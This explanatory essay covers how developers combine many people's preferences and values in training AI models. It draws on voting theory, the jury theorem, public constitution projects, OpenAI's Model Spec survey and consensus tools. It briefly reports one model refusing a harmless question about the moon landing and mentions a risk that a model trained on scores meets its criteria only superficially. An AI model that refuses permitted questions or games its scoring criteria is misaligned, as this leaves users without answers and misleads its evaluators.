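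According to Halpern and colleagues, if each person's utility is a weighted sum of features, two comparisons per person are enough, under some conditions, to work out the whole distribution of preferences. Developers could then maximise the product of utilities or use another rule that favours equality. This is compatible with the theorem about affine combinations because the model also assumes that utility has no added constant, so the features fix each person's zero. The time an annotator takes to decide may also indicate how strong a preference is.

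With still more information, developers can recover the average reward exactly. Suppose someone from every group judges each pair, and developers keep only the cases where they all agree. In the original vote, two people gain 1 from A and the third gains 5 from B. If these gains are the reward differences in a Bradley–Terry model, the odds that all three pick A rather than all picking B are e¹ × e¹ × e⁻⁵, or e⁻³. B therefore wins the unanimous cases by about 20 to 1, even though a majority of these noisy voters usually picks A. The exponent of −3 is exactly the total reward for A minus the total for B.

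The drawback is that all three agree in only 7.5% of cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of user, a method that trains the language model directly on such data is guaranteed to find the best policy only if it discards every disagreement. Developers can keep the disagreements by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging them, but that takes more training and storage.

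The team tested the approach on Llama-3-8B with three types of simulated user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. When the training data contained only cases where all three types agreed, the reward model matched the true average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, up from 89.6% with ordinary anonymous data. For a language model trained directly on the comparisons, the figure rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. Ordinary training therefore lost far less in this test than the worst-case theorems allow. But the simulated users differed only in the length they liked, and none had much more at stake than the others.

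## Asking people what is good for everyone

A group can ask every member what would be best for all of them, instead of adding up what each person wants. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought a people should make its laws this way. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he distinguished the *will of all*, which is only a sum of private wills, from the *general will*, which concerns the common interest. He argued that when an assembly votes on a law, the question is whether the law agrees with the general will, not whether each citizen likes it. A citizen on the losing side should therefore conclude that she was wrong about the general will.

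This would be strange advice for Tess if she, Ruth and Sam each voted for the option they gained from. She knew that B would give her 5, and two votes for A don't show otherwise. But if all three were judging which option was better for the group, the other two votes are evidence against her opinion, and she may have reason to reconsider.

### Votes that mix two questions

A ballot doesn't show whether someone voted for what they want or for what they think is best for everyone. If some voters do one and some do the other, the result may match neither what most people want nor what most think is best, a problem the philosopher Jonathan Wolff described in 1994. Suppose 100 residents vote on closing a road to cars. Closing it would benefit 40 of them and inconvenience the other 60. Only 20 residents think it would be best for the town, 8 among the 40 and 12 among the 60. If the 40 vote for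 what they want and the 60 vote for what they think is best for the town, the closure passes 52 to 48, even though it inconveniences most residents and most don't think it is best for the town.

| How the residents vote | For closing | Against |
|---|---|---|
| All vote for their own interest | 40 | 60 |
| All vote for what they think best for the town | 20 | 80 |
| The 40 vote for their interest, the 60 for what they think best | 52 | 48 |

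In the last row the road closes, although most residents would lose by it and most think it bad for the town.

Rousseau hoped that private interests would cancel out if citizens were well informed and did not form factions. But interests cancel out only if they are about equally common on both sides, and among Ruth, Sam and Tess they are not.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet gave a reason to trust votes about the common good in 1785, in the same work that described majority cycles. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each of three voters has a 60% chance of getting it right. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, which is better than any one voter. Larger groups do better still, provided that each voter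 is right more often than not:

| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.648 | about 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | about 0.02 |

The theorem assumes that there is a correct answer, that each voter has a better than even chance of finding it, and that one voter's mistakes don't make another's more likely. These assumptions can all hold when a jury decides whether a man committed a robbery, but they are harder to defend when a town's voters decide what is good for the town.

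Some questions about the common good have correct answers, such as whether a clinic would save more lives than a new ambulance. But people who agree on all such facts may still disagree about whether it matters more to increase total well-being or to help the worst off. Philosophers dispute whether that question has a correct answer, and Condorcet's jury theorem can't settle the dispute because it assumes that a correct answer exists.

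Even if there is a correct answer, voters may be more likely to get it wrong than right. We can check people's past record on factual questions, but we have no agreed record of who was right about values. If a prejudice is common enough to lower each voter's chance of being right to 0.4, the majority in a group of 101 is almost certain to be wrong, and adding more voters makes a wrong result even more likely.

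Voters who grew up with the same schools, newspapers and religion tend to make the same mistakes. If all 101 voters copied their opinion from one newspaper that is right 60% of the time, the majority would be right 60% of the time too.

The philosopher Franz Dietrich argued in 2008 that we can't be justified in assuming both competence and independence. Suppose each voter has a 70% chance of being right on four-fifths of questions, but only a 20% chance on the rest, which are misleading. On average, each voter is right 60% of the time. The majority in a large group will get nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it will be right about 80% of the time, no matter how many more people vote. We could expect the theorem's 98% only if we knew that the question wasn't one of the misleading ones.

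With three or more options, fallible voters can produce a majority cycle even when there is a correct ranking. The mathematician Peyton Young showed in 1988 that if voters are slightly more likely to be right than wrong about each pair, the Borda winner is the option most likely to be best. The Borda rule, which reward models approximately follow, is therefore a sensible way to combine the opinions of unreliable judges of a single fact. This defence does not apply when people want different things.

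### What annotators report

Developers often give annotators written guidelines as well as general criteria such as helpfulness. An annotator who follows the guidelines is like a juror applying a law she may dislike. The developer learns from her choice which answer fits the guidelines, but can't learn from even a thousand such choices whether the guidelines are good. Shared guidelines also make errors less independent, since a badly worded instruction misleads all the annotators at once.

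But guidelines never cover every case, and annotators fill the gaps with their own tastes and values. Suppose 61 annotators pick answer A and 40 pick answer B. If each independently has a 60% chance of recognising the correct answer, and both answers were equally likely to be correct beforehand, the odds that A is correct are 1.5 to the power of 21, or about 5,000 to 1. A developer who accepts these assumptions can reasonably record A as the right answer and discard the 40 picks for B as mistakes. But if the annotators were expressing preferences, about two in five of them want B. Halpern and colleagues note that methods which treat annotators as interchangeable have worked well on tasks where people largely agree. That success gives little support to using these methods on tasks where people often disagree.

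Conitzer and colleagues suggest that developers give annotators a fixed list of principles and ask them to justify each ranking by how well the answers satisfy each principle. A model could then learn separately how answers rate on each principle and how people weigh the principles against one another. This would help developers distinguish an annotator who misjudged an answer's accuracy from one who cares less about accuracy.

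Developers could also try to correct people's answers for known biases, but Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the "true" values behind those answers correspond to anything real. They also warn that a developer could use such corrections to remove inconvenient feedback.

### A constitution written by the public

AI companies have also asked the public how a model should treat everybody. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had members of the public write principles for a language model. For this project, described in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative in age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never heard of generative AI, because an earlier trial had produced poor data. The survey company's tools did not allow them to balance the sample by race.

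Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The team supplied the first 21 statements, seven of which came directly from Anthropic's existing principles. Participants then submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the team removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and irrelevant suggestions, 275 remained.

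To choose among them, the team used a score called *group-aware consensus*. The software sorts participants into groups by how they voted, estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement, and multiplies the shares. Here it found two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. If the larger group has 65% of the participants, two statements might score as follows:

| Support in the larger group | Support in the smaller group | Overall support | Score |
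|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 76% | 0.38 |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

The lowest-scoring statement in the constitution scored 0.723, so only the statement in the bottom row would qualify. The team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, because Anthropic's own constitution had 95. It had no theory of how much agreement is enough.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right, because a statement can fail even with the support of three-quarters of participants. But the score protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. If a tenth of each group strongly objects to a statement and everyone else agrees, the statement scores 0.81 and becomes a principle.

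The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge and mathematics tests, and raters found them about equally helpful. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. Huang and colleagues also report a small difference in how harmful raters found the two models, but they label the score inconsistently, so it is unclear which model did better.

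Surprisingly, the public's model gave answers that resembled Americans' own political opinions slightly less. Its scores were two to three percentage points lower for every group from very conservative to very liberal, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. This makes sense if participants were answering Rousseau's question. Someone with strong political views may think a chatbot for everybody should avoid politics, and a reward model trained on which political answers she likes would not capture that.

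None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its principles. More than a year later, *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely such models follow particular principles. The project involved a thousand people and had a small effect on Anthropic's products, though most surveys achieve less. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said that it had added a principle from this research about respect for disability rights. This was one of dozens of principles.

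### OpenAI's survey and its Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people who could read English, from 19 countries, with about a third living in the United States. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each request and explained the ranking.

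The company told participants to rank the answers by their own preference, which is a slightly different question from the one the Polis project asked. A participant could rank an answer highly because she would like to receive it or because she thought everyone should. The written explanations help to distinguish these two reasons.

OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings matched participants' rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec's content.

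Researchers and a language model looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreements, and staff decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, OpenAI clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience. Participants also showed substantial support for political content tailored to particular people, but the company rejected this because of the risk of mass political targeting. Participants supported allowing erotica for consenting adults as well, and OpenAI postponed a decision on it.

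OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overruling participants on political targeting. Each participant judged single answers and had no reason to think about what would happen if millions of people received personalised propaganda, a situation that resembles the public goods game. But by the same argument, the ranking was poor evidence of what participants thought best for everyone, and OpenAI did not ask them about its final proposals.

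In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to study people's reasons. Participants had also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, and could add their own. After cleaning, the team had about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. Some conflicted. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid religious commentary unless asked, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. The team kept a full list and also made a short one, with up to four popular and compatible criteria per request. The short list includes neither of these two criteria.

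To score an answer against the full list, the team weighted each criterion by its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as one with the same average rating from a single person. Adding up the ratings instead would make it count 16 times as much. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single correct way to combine the ratings and that the short list often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives among participants.

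In a follow-up with new answers, people preferred the answer with the higher score a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's average ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the same order. The team also scored five models from the GPT-5 family, which typically met about two of the four criteria on the short list. The team presents the scores as a tool for diagnosis and research, and warns that a model trained to maximise them might learn to meet the criteria only superficially.

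These projects changed a document and produced a measurement, but neither study shows that a released model behaves differently because of what the public said. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that staff from many departments approve the Spec's final text and that released models do not yet fully follow it. In OpenAI's tests, newer models complied better than older ones, but the tests don't separate the effect of public input from that of other changes in training.

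### Statements and notes that opposing sides accept

Participants in these projects voted or ranked answers largely on their own. The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024, helps a small group to write a joint statement. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in free and equal discussion. The procedure has four steps:

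1. Each person writes an opinion on a question such as whether Britain should lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them.
3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the winning statement.
4. People write criticisms, and the system uses them to draft a revised statement.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. In one comparison, participants preferred the system's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants chosen at random, so this doesn't show that the system is better than a professional mediator. Groups were also less divided after the discussion than before.

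The second model predicts what people will endorse, and they may endorse something that is untrue or not good for them. The system did not check facts, so it could produce a clear and popular statement of a false belief that the group shared. A vague statement may also win support because each side reads it differently. The experiments changed what participants said about public policy, but they did not test letting groups decide how a chatbot should behave.

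Community Notes, a system on the social network X, also looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. The system predicts each rating as

average rating + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

It estimates these numbers from the ratings alone, without asking anybody about their politics. Suppose the average rating is 0.5, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, and raters have viewpoints of +1 or −1 and are equally lenient. If 80 raters on one side approve a note and 20 on the other reject it, a slant of 0.5 accounts for every rating, and the note's score is 0. If 70% of each side approve another note, its slant is 0 and its score is 0.2, even though fewer raters approve it. With 90% approval on each side, the score is 0.4, which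 is about the level at which X shows a note to everyone. The real system shrinks these numbers towards zero, the score more strongly than the slant, so it is stricter than in this example.

The jury theorem helps explain why this kind of agreement is good evidence about facts. The theorem assumes that votes are independent, but people on the same side often make the same mistakes. People are less likely to believe a false claim that favors the other side, so a note that both sides approve is more likely to be accurate than one that only one side approves. But both sides will still approve a false note if they share the same mistake.

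Meta began testing a similar system in the United States in 2025, starting from X's published algorithm. That year, X began allowing AI systems to write notes, while people still rated them. Haiwen Li and colleagues propose using these ratings to train the models that write the notes. This would reward a model for convincing people who usually disagree with each other, whereas ordinary pooled feedback can reward it for pleasing the larger side.

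### Who sets the terms

All these procedures depend on choices that organisers make before anyone votes, starting with whom to ask. Huang and colleagues asked only Americans, although people elsewhere also use Anthropic's models. OpenAI's survey covered more countries but left out everyone who doesn't read English. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from citizens' assemblies, which select members to reflect a whole population, or letting people elect representatives or delegate their votes. AI systems may also affect small children and animals, who would need others to speak for them.

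Organisers also choose the questions. OpenAI selected the requests and generated the answers, so participants could judge only the answers they were given. Polis lets people add statements, but moderators decide which ones stay. Huang and colleagues removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing a model's constitution can't give it the ability to report crimes. That is a fair technical reason, but some participants may have cared more about reporting illegal activity than about anything on the final list.

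Then somebody has to decide what happens when popular principles conflict. Huang and colleagues' participants voted on each principle separately, and the team left the trade-offs to the model. Separate votes can even produce a contradiction. Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tess vote on three statements about a chatbot:

| Statement | Ruth | Sam | Tess | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It should answer every medical question | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
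| Questions about fatal doses are medical questions | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| It should answer questions about fatal doses | Yes | No | No | No |

A majority's answers can be inconsistent even when each person's answers are consistent. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can always avoid this problem if it treats people equally, accepts any consistent set of opinions, and decides every statement in the same way from the votes on that statement alone.

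Requiring more agreement helps prevent contradictions. If a group adopts a position only when more than two-thirds of its members support it, fewer than a third reject each of any three adopted positions, so at least one person accepts all three. The three positions are therefore consistent as long as that person's views are. But the group will then have no position on many contested questions, and the model still has to respond when a user asks about them. Logically consistent principles can also conflict in practice, as honesty and kindness do when someone asks for an opinion on a bad poem.

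Wide agreement is also not a reliable test of whether a principle is good. In the United States in 1850, no statement condemning slavery would have won the support of both slaveholders and abolitionists. A rule that rewards agreement between opposing groups would have excluded any such statement, and enslaved people would probably not have been in the sample. The rule favours whoever benefits from the status quo, because each group can veto changes to it.

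### The case for choosing openly

Defenders of public input can accept much of this and still reply that somebody will decide how a model behaves. If developers don't openly choose a rule for combining preferences, their training method will apply one anyway, so Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the rule deliberately. In one of their proposals, several people rank the answers to each request, and the developer combines their rankings with a published voting rule before training a reward model. In another, a model learns to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, and the developer applies the rule to the predicted ratings of a representative population. Either way, outsiders could see the rule and argue for a different one.

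Developers don't always need to pick one winner. They could use a voting rule that selects several answers and have the chatbot present them together, or build different systems for groups that want different things. Conitzer and colleagues warn that separate systems could divide people unnecessarily or conflict with one another.

They expect the open use of social choice methods to make AI systems fairer, more accurate on factual questions, and more widely accepted. The argument from accuracy relies on something like the jury theorem, so it is strongest when a question has a correct answer. OpenAI writes that models often face questions with "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". If people disagree because no correct answer exists, asking more people can't make the result more accurate.

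The argument from fairness avoids this problem. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom Huang and colleagues cite, thinks developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair rather than search for the true moral theory. People may accept a rule they voted against if the procedure gave them an equal say. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* adds that the public can read and debate a written constitution much more easily than the individual choices of paid annotators.

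But an equal say in choosing the rules does not make the rules correct. A resident who lost a fair vote on closing the road may have good reason to obey the closure while still believing, perhaps rightly, that the town made a mistake.
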